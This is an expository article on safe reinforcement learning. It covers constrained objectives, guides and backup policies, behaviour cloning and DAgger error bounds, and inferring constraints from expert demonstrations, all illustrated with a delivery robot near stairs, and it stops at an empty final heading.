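# Learning safe behaviour from guides, backup policies and expert demonstrations in reinforcement learning

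## Why would a learning agent need a guide, a backup policy or an expert to copy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and observing what happens. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a delivery robot, its position, its speed and any obstacles) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how good the step was for the task. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing this policy to collect more reward. Training usually runs in episodes, in which the agent acts for a limited number of steps before someone puts it back in a starting state.

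The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The process is "Markov" because this probability depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. $r(s,a)$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Writing $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

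$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\bigr]$$

At the start the agent knows neither $P$ nor $r$. It learns about them by trying actions, and most algorithms add some randomness so that it tries enough different ones. Under the common "ε-greedy" rule, for instance, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently estimates to be best. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that such exploration ignores risk, so a helicopter learning to hover this way may crash constantly.

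### Learning about harm by causing it

Suppose the delivery robot works on a floor with an open staircase. Its initial policy treats the top step like any other patch of floor. The robot's estimate of the value of driving forward there changes only after it has done so, or has driven forward somewhere it treats as similar, and received a bad reward. Transfer between similar states reduces the number of falls, but the robot still has to fall once before it has anything to transfer. Explicit estimates of risk have the same problem. García and Fernández discuss a 2005 method by Geibel and Wysotzki that learns the probability of ending in an error state, but the agent must visit error states repeatedly before the estimate is useful.

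Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a two-action problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Suppose the agent picks action 1 with probability $p$. It ends in Hell with probability $p$ if action 1 is the bad one, and with probability $1-p$ if action 2 is. At least one of those probabilities is a half or more, so no rule beats a coin toss in the worst case. A better learning algorithm does not help, because the agent has no information about which action is bad. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the corresponding point about safety constraints, that nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about the environment.

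*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that an agent whose performance eventually approaches the best attainable must try everything infinitely often, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible. If that event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to bring its destruction about. The theorem describes the limit of infinite time, so it doesn't predict when a real robot will break. It also excludes environments that give near-maximal reward forever, where an agent could sensibly stop exploring. Even so, it is a problem for anyone who wants both eventual optimality and safe exploration from trial and error. Eventual optimality is also less reassuring than it sounds. As Plaut and colleagues note, the usual definition judges the agent from its current state,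 so an agent already in Hell, where all actions are equally bad, counts as optimal.

Learning theory has mostly assumed that catastrophe is impossible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that trial and error works only under this assumption, either because no action has irreversible effects or because the agent starts afresh in each episode. A simulator meets that condition, so the agent could make its mistakes there, but this works only as far as the simulator is accurate. García and Fernández report that parameters learned in simulation often fail to carry over to real machines, partly because heavy optimisation exploits the simulator's simplifications. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in use that nobody included in the laboratory.

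### Three demands under one word

Most current work writes safety as a constraint. A constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in 1999, adds a safety cost $c(s,a)$, a signal separate from reward that counts unsafe events, and a limit $d$ on its expected total. With $c_t$ for the safety cost at step $t$, the problem becomes:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\,c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\bigr] \le d$$

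One could instead train the agent to maximise the reward minus a weighted cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, object that the designer must then tune the weight, with no guarantee that the resulting policy keeps the cost within any particular limit.

The formula leaves open *when* the constraint has to hold. Many algorithms satisfy it only once training has converged, and the usual method of solution shows why. It replaces the reward with $r - \lambda c$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price on safety cost, and it adjusts the price during training:

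$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size. The penalty weight increases when the cost of the current policy exceeds the limit. If the algorithm measures that cost by running the policy in the real world, it corrects the policy only after the damage is done. Such a method delivers a safe *final* policy. This may be enough for a policy that trains in a simulator and stays fixed afterwards, and García and Fernández concede that the choice of exploration strategy then matters little for safety.

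A stricter requirement is that the expected safety cost stay within the limit *throughout* training, so that $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$ for the policy $\pi_n$ of every episode $n$. Vignola and colleagues prove a high-probability guarantee of this kind, as do Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Both guarantees require prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues assume an approximate model of the environment with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy whose expected cost stays below the limit by a fixed margin in every environment the bound allows. Wendl and colleagues assume a conservative policy that already satisfies the constraint, which in practice comes from a simulator or previously collected data.

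Even this stricter demand permits accidents. Suppose the safety cost is 1 when the delivery robot falls down the stairs, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, $J_c$ is the probability of a fall per episode. If the limit is $d = 0.01$, a policy with a 1% chance of falling satisfies the constraint in every episode, but over 1,000 independent episodes it will fall about ten times. The probability of no falls is $0.99^{1000}$, or roughly one in 23,000. To reduce the chance of *any* fall in those 1,000 episodes to 1%, the limit would have to be about 0.00001, a thousand times lower. An expected total also doesn't show how harm is distributed. If the cost measures damage, a robot that does one unit of damage in every episode has the same expected cost as a robot that does 100 units in one episode out of a hundred.

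For some purposes none of this matters. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends limits on a whole episode's expected cost for things like energy consumption, and treats constraints at every single step as indispensable for avoiding accidents. (Its per-step constraint still bounds an expectation, so a small chance of an accident at each step remains.)

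The third demand is that no catastrophe happen at any time. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a form of constraint in which the expectation disappears:

$$\Pr\bigl(c_0 + \gamma_c\, c_1 + \cdots + \gamma_c^{H} c_H \le \xi\bigr) = 1$$

The sum runs over steps 0 to $H$ of an episode, with its own discount factor $\gamma_c$ and a threshold $\xi$. If the threshold is zero, the policy must have no chance of an unsafe event. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires constraints to hold with probability one during training as well. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit, where one violation can do irreversible damage. They add that learning algorithms struggle with such hard constraints, and that engineers often enforce them from outside the learner, for example with a filter that replaces unsafe actions.

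Avoiding catastrophe with probability one is hard to guarantee in a noisy environment. A more workable goal is to keep the *total* chance of catastrophe small, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell distinguish from keeping the average chance per step small. Suppose the chance of catastrophe at step $t$, given none so far, is $1/(t+1)$. This chance and its average over time both shrink steadily, but the chance of surviving $T$ steps is $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdots\frac{T}{T+1} = \frac{1}{T+1}$, which is 1% after 99 steps. An agent's average risk per step can therefore keep falling while catastrophe becomes almost certain.

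The meaning of "catastrophe" depends partly on the definition one chooses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell use the word for any irreparable harm, even a crashed robotic vehicle or a serious medical error. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat it as a matter of degree, since a robot that knocks over a vase makes things worse but not catastrophically so. They place an agent's expected performance on a scale between the value attained with no agent and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. This scale suits questions about misaligned goals, but a yes-or-no definition is more useful for safe exploration, where a catastrophe is an outcome that must not happen even once because it is irreparable or unacceptable.

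### Who acts, when, and what the learner receives

If an agent cannot safely learn for itself what is dangerous, that knowledge has to come from another source. The main sources are guides, backup policies and expert demonstrations, which differ in who is acting when something could go wrong.

| Source | Who acts | When the source contributes | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | The expert during recording; the learned policy afterwards | Before the agent acts | A fixed set of states with the expert's actions |
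| Guide | The agent or the guide, step by step | While the agent learns | The guide's action in the current state, or the experience that follows when the guide acts |
| Backup policy | The task policy until danger threatens; then the backup policy | At any moment of danger, in training or in use | Protection, and in some methods a signal to avoid takeovers |

For the delivery robot, demonstrations would be recordings of a careful operator driving it around the building, showing what to do in the places the operator went. A guide would be an operator on call with a remote control, who could advise on the places the robot itself reaches, including odd corners that only a beginner gets into. A rule called the gate decides at each step whether the robot or the operator acts. It may let the robot ask for help, or let the operator step in unasked, as human overseers did in a well-known experiment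 on Atari games.

A backup policy can be much simpler than a guide or an expert. It might only brake and reverse away from the stairs, without being able to deliver a parcel. The task policy pursues reward, and the backup policy overrides it. Braking doesn't help once the robot is falling, so the backup policy must take over while the robot is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup policy can bring it to safety.

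Real systems mix these roles. In the method of Wendl and colleagues, a conservative policy serves as a backup by taking over whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost would reach the limit. The same policy also guides learning. The agent trains in a learned model of the world, where each simulated run ends as soon as the takeover rule is triggered. The agent then receives only the reward that the conservative policy is expected to earn from that point, which gives it a reason to find safe behaviour that earns more than the conservative policy would.

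### The names, and where the ideas came from

Papers use different terms for similar roles. García and Fernández use "teacher" both for whoever records demonstrations and for whoever advises the agent during learning. The adviser may be a person or a simple controller and need not be an expert in the task. Plaut and colleagues say "mentor", and other papers say "guardian" or "expert" for much the same thing. "Guide" here covers all of these and means a policy or person that the agent can query for an action, or that acts in its place, while it learns. The "student" is the policy in training. "Expert" often means whoever provided the demonstrations, who may never interact with the student. The "policy prior" of Wendl and colleagues is a backup policy when it is used to protect the agent.

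García and Fernández trace the idea of a program that learns from outside advice to John McCarthy in 1959. In 1992 Clouse and Utgoff built an interface that let a human teacher watch a reinforcement learner and supply the right action when this seemed necessary. In Clouse's 1997 work, the learner could request help itself when its estimates for all the actions were close together. Much of the early practical interest came from model helicopters, where errors are expensive. Abbeel and Ng recorded a teacher's flights, learned a model of the helicopter's dynamics from them, and used the model to compute a policy before testing that policy on the real helicopter.

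The 2015 survey's classification of this work is still useful. It separates methods that change what the agent optimises from methods that change how it explores. Within the second group, it distinguishes three uses of outside knowledge: initial knowledge, demonstrations and teacher advice. The constrained objective belongs to the first group and has since become the field's prevalent formalism, according to Kushwaha and colleagues. The survey has no separate class for backup policies. It lists a 2008 method by Hans and colleagues under teacher advice, although the "teacher" is a policy designed to maximise the lowest future reward, which is close to what people now call a backup.

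García and Fernández argue that each of the three uses has limits. Initial knowledge gives the learner a good start and reduces early accidents, but it does not stop later exploration from reaching catastrophic states. Teacher advice can protect the agent during exploration if the agent asks for help early enough or a teacher watches all the time. Demonstrations let the agent derive its policy offline, and therefore safely, but the teacher's quality limits the learner's, and the agent may still meet a state that no demonstration covers.

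## What does an agent learn by copying a safe expert?

The simplest way to turn expert demonstrations into a policy is behaviour cloning. It treats imitation as supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from labelled examples. Each recorded step supplies one example, with the state $s_i$ as the input and the expert's action $a_i$ as the label. Given $M$ recorded steps, the learning algorithm searches a class of policies $\Pi$ for the one that disagrees with the expert least often:

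$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\pi(s_i)\neq a_i\bigr]$$

In practice, the algorithm usually minimises a smoother measure of error, such as the squared difference between the agent's steering angle and the expert's. The delivery robot learns to predict what the operator would do in states like the recorded ones. It doesn't learn to estimate the consequences of its actions, or why the operator kept away from the stairs.

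### How small errors add up

Supervised learning normally assumes that the examples a model sees in use resemble those it was trained on. A cloned policy breaks this assumption because its own actions determine which states it reaches next. One wrong turn can take the robot somewhere the operator never drove, where its predictions may be poor and lead to further errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the classical bound on how much these errors can worsen performance, which two of them had proved earlier.

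Take an episode of $T$ steps with a safety cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $J_c$ be the expected undiscounted total. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with a deterministic expert $\pi^*$ at step $t$ of the *expert's* runs, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the episode. The bound then follows in four steps:

1. Start the expert and the cloned policy in the same state and expose them to the same chance events. Until they first disagree, they visit the same states and pay the same costs.
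2. The first disagreement comes at step $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon_t$, because the cloned policy is still in a state from the expert's run.
3. After that, nothing is known about the cloned policy's behaviour. At worst it pays 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ remaining steps, where the expert would have paid 0.
4. Adding up over all steps gives

$$J_c(\hat\pi)-J_c(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; \epsilon T^2$$

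One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the agent can err, and the other from the number of steps that a single error can spoil. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$.

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the bound is 1,000 bad steps, which is every step in the episode. An actual worst case is somewhat better. If an error is equally likely at every step and the first one ruins the rest of the episode, the expected number of bad steps is $1{,}000-\sum_{t=1}^{1000}0.999^t$, or about 368. So a policy that matches the expert 99.9% of the time can still average more than one bad step in three. If each error spoiled only its own step, the expected total would be $\epsilon T = 1$.

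### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues get close to the second figure with an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The expert first performs the task, and the algorithm clones a policy from the recording. The algorithm then runs that policy, and the expert gives the right action for each state the policy reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on the whole dataset, and repeats the process. It finally keeps the policy that does best on a validation test. The expert now acts as a guide, and the training data include states that the learner's own errors led to.

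DAgger's guarantee depends on how much one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let $Q^*_k(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert, with $k$ steps left in the episode. The recoverability condition is that, for some number $u$,

$$Q^*_k(s,a)-Q^*_k(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u$$

for every action and every state the learner can reach. To see why this helps, imagine the expert controlling a whole episode, and then hand control to the learner for the first step, the first two steps, and so on. Each extra step matters only if the learner disagrees with the expert there, and then it adds at most $u$. After $T$ such extensions the learner controls the whole episode, and the total extra cost is at most $u\,\epsilon\,T$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the *learner* visits.

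DAgger finds a policy that nearly meets this bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, which may be higher than in plain cloning because one policy has to fit more varied situations. The theorem assumes unlimited runs in each round and a training loss that is bounded, strongly convex (so it has a single minimum) and at least as large as the rate of disagreement with the expert.

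With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the extra loss is about 1 if $u = 1$ and about 10 if $u = 10$. The guarantee is weakest for catastrophic mistakes. If a single wrong action sends the robot down the stairs and every later step counts as a loss, $u$ can be as large as 1,000, and the bound is then no better than the one for plain cloning.

Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game whose track floats in space, with a human supplying the correct steering. Plain cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were all alike and never included a recovery from a mistake. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., policies trained with DAgger learned to free themselves from obstacles, while cloned policies often got stuck because the expert always jumped from further away and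 never had to get free.

The kart could fall off the track safely because the game put it back. On a real robot, a fall could cause damage, and the half-trained policy would be in control while the expert labelled the states it reached. DAgger can let the expert take some of the actions during data collection, but it chooses those moments at random, regardless of danger. Giving the expert control at dangerous moments requires a gate, which decides when the expert takes over.

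### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade, the $T^2$ bound was a standard argument for querying the expert during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a different training loss can remove much of the penalty without any queries. Their version of behaviour cloning minimises the logarithmic loss, the sum of $\log\bigl(1/\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\bigr)$ over the recorded steps, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. This loss was already common in practice. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy satisfies

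$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log\bigl(2|\Pi|/\delta\bigr)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrated episodes, $R$ is the largest total reward an episode can give, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The length of the episode does not appear, except through $R$ if reward accrues at every step.

The proof counts episodes containing any disagreement, whereas the older argument counted steps. An episode without a disagreement loses nothing, and an episode with one loses at most $R$. The chance of at least one disagreement is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because both visit the same states until the first disagreement. Moving from training to use therefore adds no further factor of $T$. This is consistent with the classical bound. A policy with $\epsilon = 0.001$ over 1,000 steps disagrees with the expert once per episode on average,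 so it needs more demonstrations to become accurate over whole episodes.

The result assumes that the expert is deterministic, that the policy class contains the expert exactly, and that one set of parameters serves every step, so that $\log|\Pi|$ does not grow with $T$. If each step has a separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the quadratic penalty returns for tasks with reward at every step. If the class contains only an approximation to the expert, the approximation error can again be multiplied by $T$. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, although a condition similar to recoverability reduces this to $T$.

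Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these assumptions, no algorithm that queries the expert can do better across all policy classes. DAgger can still help for particular classes, such as those with separate parameters at each step. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not widen the gap between imitator and expert. The gap did widen in a bracket-matching task, because longer sequences required a more complex expert. Each imitator had the same neural network architecture as its expert, so the policy class was certain to contain the expert, which nobody can ensure when the expert is a human operator.

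### Continuous actions and exponential error

The proof also requires the learner to match the expert's action *exactly* most of the time. This is reasonable for a choice among four buttons, but not for a steering angle, where 12.30 degrees does not match the expert's 12.31. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can reduce its numerical error to $1/n$ while its rate of exact agreement remains zero. The relevant question is then how the system amplifies small deviations.

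Their main theorem assumes that the expert is smooth and deterministic, and that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, with or without the expert's control. The learner sees only demonstrations and does not know the system's dynamics. These conditions look favourable, but for every algorithm that returns a smooth deterministic policy, there is a problem in which the policy's cost in use is at least a constant times $1.05^T\epsilon_n$, up to a ceiling. The term $\epsilon_n$ is an imitation error that a learner can achieve on the expert's states with $n$ demonstrations. Adding the same random noise in every state does not help.

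A one-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Let the robot's deviation from its path evolve as

$$x_{t+1} = \sigma\rho\,x_t + a_t$$

where $\rho > 1$ is known and $\sigma$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The expert knows the sign and keeps the deviation at zero, so its recordings reveal nothing about $\sigma$. Near zero, any smooth policy behaves roughly like $a_t = kx_t$ for some constant $k$. It multiplies the deviation by $\rho + k$ if the sign is positive and by $k - \rho$ if it is negative, and one of these is at least $\rho$ in size. With $\rho = 1.05$, a deviation of 0.001 grows to 1 in about 142 steps. This toy system drifts away if left alone. The full proof uses two-dimensional systems that would settle by themselves but become unstable when the learner applies the wrong correction.

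If the system may be unstable without the expert's control, the error grows by a factor of $2^T$ over $T$ steps when there are enough dimensions, and no policy or algorithm avoids this. An error of 0.001 then reaches 1 in about ten steps.

These are worst cases. The simulated walker of Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, but its error did not grow with the length of the episode. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to avoid exponential growth in error. A learner that knows the dynamics can restrict itself to stabilising policies. Ordinary cloning can succeed if the expert's control is stabilising and the demonstrations spread out sufficiently around the usual path, for example because noise perturbs the expert. "Action chunking", in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, avoided exponential growth in their simulations of the hard system. *Action Chunking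 and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and exploratory data as remedies, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent the growth.

In one simulation, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell as training continued, but its cost in use rose. A developer who judged safety by the held-out error alone would have kept the more dangerous policy.

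### Why 99.99% agreement can still be unsafe

Even without compounding, a low average error says little about catastrophe, because small risks accumulate over steps as they do over episodes. Suppose a cloned policy makes a fatal error with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one in 10,000 steps is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.63$$

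At five decisions per second, the rate used for the kart, 10,000 steps take about 33 minutes.

An average also doesn't show where the errors are. If the top of the stairs accounts for one recorded step in 10,000, a robot that drives over the edge on every visit can still agree with the operator 99.99% of the time. Demonstrations contain few or no examples of such places, which raises the separate problem of what they must cover.

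The newer theory does not remove this difficulty. Suppose the reward is 1 for each episode without a catastrophe, so that $R = 1$. With only two candidate policies and 95% confidence, the bound of Foster and colleagues on the added risk per episode is about $35/n$ after $n$ demonstrated episodes. Certifying an added risk of one in a million with this bound would take about 35 million demonstrated episodes.

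### Why reward training can undo imitated safety

Developers often use a cloned policy as the starting point for reinforcement learning, since the expert may be slow or suboptimal. García and Fernández warn that initial knowledge doesn't stop later exploration from reaching catastrophic states, and this applies to cloned policies too. Unsafe behaviour can also earn more reward than the expert's behaviour.

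Suppose the delivery robot earns 100 for a delivery and loses 1 per step. The operator always took a 30-step route, for a return of 70. A 20-step route along the edge of the stairs carries a 1% chance of a fall, which forfeits the delivery. Its expected return is at least $0.99\times 100-20 = 79$. The cloned policy starts on the long route, but an algorithm that maximises reward will move it to the short one, which is correct under its objective. The designer would have to penalise a fall by more than 900 to reverse this preference, and could not get that number from the demonstrations.

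One remedy is to penalise the agent for departing from the cloned policy. This preserves the operator's caution near the stairs, but it also preserves harmless habits, such as keeping to the left side of the corridor. A better approach would be to find out what the expert was avoiding and constrain the agent to avoid only that during reward training.

### Inferring constraints from what the expert declined to do

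Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Constraint inference assumes the reward is known and infers the constraints that would explain whatever behaviour the reward does not. An early example, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), uses the known objective and dynamics to generate trajectories that score better than the expert's. If the expert could have taken a better-scoring path and did not, that path presumably breaks a constraint. However, this does not identify which of the unvisited places along the path is forbidden.

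Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the possible answers by probability. They assume an expert who is more likely to choose a trajectory $\tau$ the higher its total reward $R(\tau)$ is. Under a set of constraints $C$, the probability of a permitted trajectory is

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau'\ \text{permitted by}\ C} e^{R(\tau')}$$

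and that of a forbidden trajectory is zero. The probability of $N$ independent demonstrations is the product of these terms, with $Z(C)^N$ in the denominator. Since the rewards of the demonstrated trajectories are fixed, the most likely constraint set is the one that permits every demonstration and makes $Z(C)$ as small as possible. It forbids the attractive trajectories that the expert never took.

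Choosing whichever constraints make the demonstrations most likely would forbid everything the expert did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time, on a single state, action or feature, and stopping when another would barely improve the match with the demonstrations. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood and looks for constraints under which the optimal policy respects the same prohibitions as the expert. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant that penalises larger constraint sets.

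Scobee and Sastry tested their method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method found the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three free squares as part of it. It needs an accurate reward and demonstrations that never violate the constraint, and its formula is exact only when actions have predictable results.

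### Forbidden, or merely useless?

Suppose the robot can reach its destination by three routes, and the operator takes the corridor on all ten runs. The last column gives the factor by which forbidding a route raises the probability of those runs, according to Scobee and Sastry's formula.

| Route | Total reward | Probability with no constraints | Effect of forbidding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the stairs | −2 | 73% | About 480,000 times higher |
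| Corridor | −3 | 27% | Impossible, since the operator used it |
| Through the storeroom | −8 | 0.2% | About 1.02 times higher |

The demonstrations are strong evidence that the stairs are prohibited, because a reward-seeking operator would usually have gone that way otherwise. They provide almost no evidence about whether the storeroom is empty or full of fragile equipment, because nobody would take such a long detour in either case. Scobee and Sastry's method had the same problem in a simulated grid. It did not detect a rule against a diagonal move away from the goal, because no sensible agent would have made that move anyway.

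A second task can show whether the storeroom is forbidden. Suppose the robot must fetch something from the far side of the storeroom, where the direct route has a reward of −2 and the corridor −6. If the operator drives through the storeroom, it cannot be forbidden. If the operator takes the corridor ten times in a row, those runs are more than $10^{17}$ times as probable if the storeroom is forbidden than if it is allowed.

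Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, build on this idea. Their example is a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They note that learning from a single task typically produces constraints that forbid everything the expert did not do, and they use varied tasks to narrow these constraints. They tested this in simulated continuous-control tasks. Using several tasks helps only if at least one gives the operator a reason to enter the place in doubt, such as the storeroom. Otherwise, more demonstrations will not show whether entering it is unsafe.

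### Preparing for the worst reward the expert's behaviour allows

An agent that has not learned whether the storeroom is forbidden still has to decide whether to enter it. Under Scobee and Sastry's method the room stays permitted, because the evidence for a constraint is too weak. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, make the opposite choice. They describe each state by a list of features, such as types of terrain, and assume that reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights $w$ between −1 and 1. Writing $\mu(\pi)$ for the expected discounted feature totals under policy $\pi$, they solve

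$$\max_\pi\;\min_{w\in W}\; w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

where $W$ contains all weights under which the expert's policy is within a chosen margin of the best possible. The agent prepares for the worst reward function that is consistent with the expert's behaviour.

Planning for the worst candidate reward can lead the agent away from what the expert did. In one example, the expert's route earns 100 under one candidate reward and 70 under another, while an alternative earns 90 under both. With a margin of 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice, so the agent takes the alternative and guarantees itself 90. A terrain that never appeared in the demonstrations can have any weight, so the agent has to assume the worst. In a test with five types of terrain, of which the expert had met four, the learned policy completely avoided the fifth.

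This method can make the agent unnecessarily cautious, and here too a second set of demonstrations reduces the problem. Huang and colleagues placed a blue and a yellow block on either side of a cart that balances a pole, without telling the agent what either block did. One expert, trained with only the blue block present, kept away from it. An agent that learned from this expert alone avoided both blocks and stayed within a narrow range. When the researchers added demonstrations from an expert that had moved freely past the yellow block, the agent extended its range in that direction. The method depends on the designer's list of features. If the list describes wet and dry floors identically, an agent trained on dry floor will treat wet floor as familiar.

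## What must demonstrations cover for the agent to be safe in rare and dangerous situations?

A robot trained only on dry floor has a coverage problem when it meets a wet one. Coverage is how well a dataset represents the states and actions that the learned policy will meet. To measure it, let $d_{\hat\pi}(s)$ be the share of its steps that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ spends in state $s$, and let $d_E(s)$ be the share of the recorded steps that the expert spent there. The coverage ratio is

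$$C=\max_s\;\frac{d_{\hat\pi}(s)}{d_E(s)}$$

Suppose the operator spent 0.1% of the recorded steps within half a metre of the stairs, and the cloned robot spends 2% of its steps there, so the ratio for that strip of floor is 20. If the robot disagrees with the operator on 0.1% of the recorded steps, all of those disagreements could be in the strip. The robot would then be wrong at every step it takes there, which is 2% of all its steps.

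Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, turn this into a bound. If the error rate on the expert's states is $\epsilon$, the error rate on the learner's own states is at most $C\epsilon$. Let $u$ again be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Over an episode of $T$ steps,

$$J_c(\hat\pi)-J_c(\pi^*)\;\le\;\min\bigl(u\,C\,\epsilon\,T,\;\epsilon\,T^2\bigr)$$

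With $\epsilon = 0.001$, $T = 1{,}000$, $u = 1$ and $C = 20$, the limit is 20 bad steps instead of 1,000.

If the operator never entered the strip, the denominator is zero and the ratio is unbounded. Two policies can then agree on every recorded step while one turns back at the stairs and the other drives over the edge. Their training errors are identical, so the developer could get either one, depending on how the learning algorithm generalises. Spencer and colleagues conclude that if the ratio is unbounded and the learner cannot represent the expert exactly, it cannot avoid error that grows with $T^2$ without querying the expert. A learner that can represent the expert and has enough data need not stray into the strip through its own mistakes. They found that the standard simulated benchmarks are of this easier kind, so good results for cloning on them are weak evidence about harder tasks.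 Even a perfect copy of the operator's recorded behaviour does not help if a passer-by pushes the robot towards the stairs.

Research on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting, uses a similar ratio, but with the best policy in the numerator and calculated over pairs of states and actions. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), a ratio of 1 means that the data come only from an expert, and a larger ratio means that they include other behaviour. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that imitation may be enough when the ratio is close to 1.

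The ratio may not be enough for rare hazards, because it compares frequencies and ignores the number of examples. Suppose a child runs out of a doorway once in 10,000 episodes, whoever is driving. The ratio for this event is 1, yet 1,000 demonstrations have about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the ratio also depends on the best policy, which nobody knows, so developers can't compute it from the dataset alone and have to estimate it.

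### Careful experts leave little evidence of danger

A good expert avoids danger, so their demonstrations may not show how to recover from it. If an operator never lets the robot near the stairs, the recordings contain no near-falls and no examples of backing away from the edge. The more careful the operator, the more episodes are needed to capture recoveries. An operator who lets the robot stray close to the edge once in 100,000 episodes has to record ten times as many episodes as one who does so once in 10,000 to supply the same number of recoveries.

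Even when the data includes dangerous situations, the expert may not have handled them well. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, warn that human driving data from unusual or dangerous situations is scarce and of lower quality, and that a policy trained on it may respond unpredictably. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, describe the same weakness.

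A lack of recoveries in the demonstrations can matter even in ordinary traffic. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to use its previous action as an input. Human drivers who brake usually keep braking for a moment, so the previous action predicts the next one almost perfectly. If the car then brakes by mistake, it keeps braking, because the recordings contain hardly any cases of a driver braking for no reason and then correcting it.

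### The arithmetic of rare events

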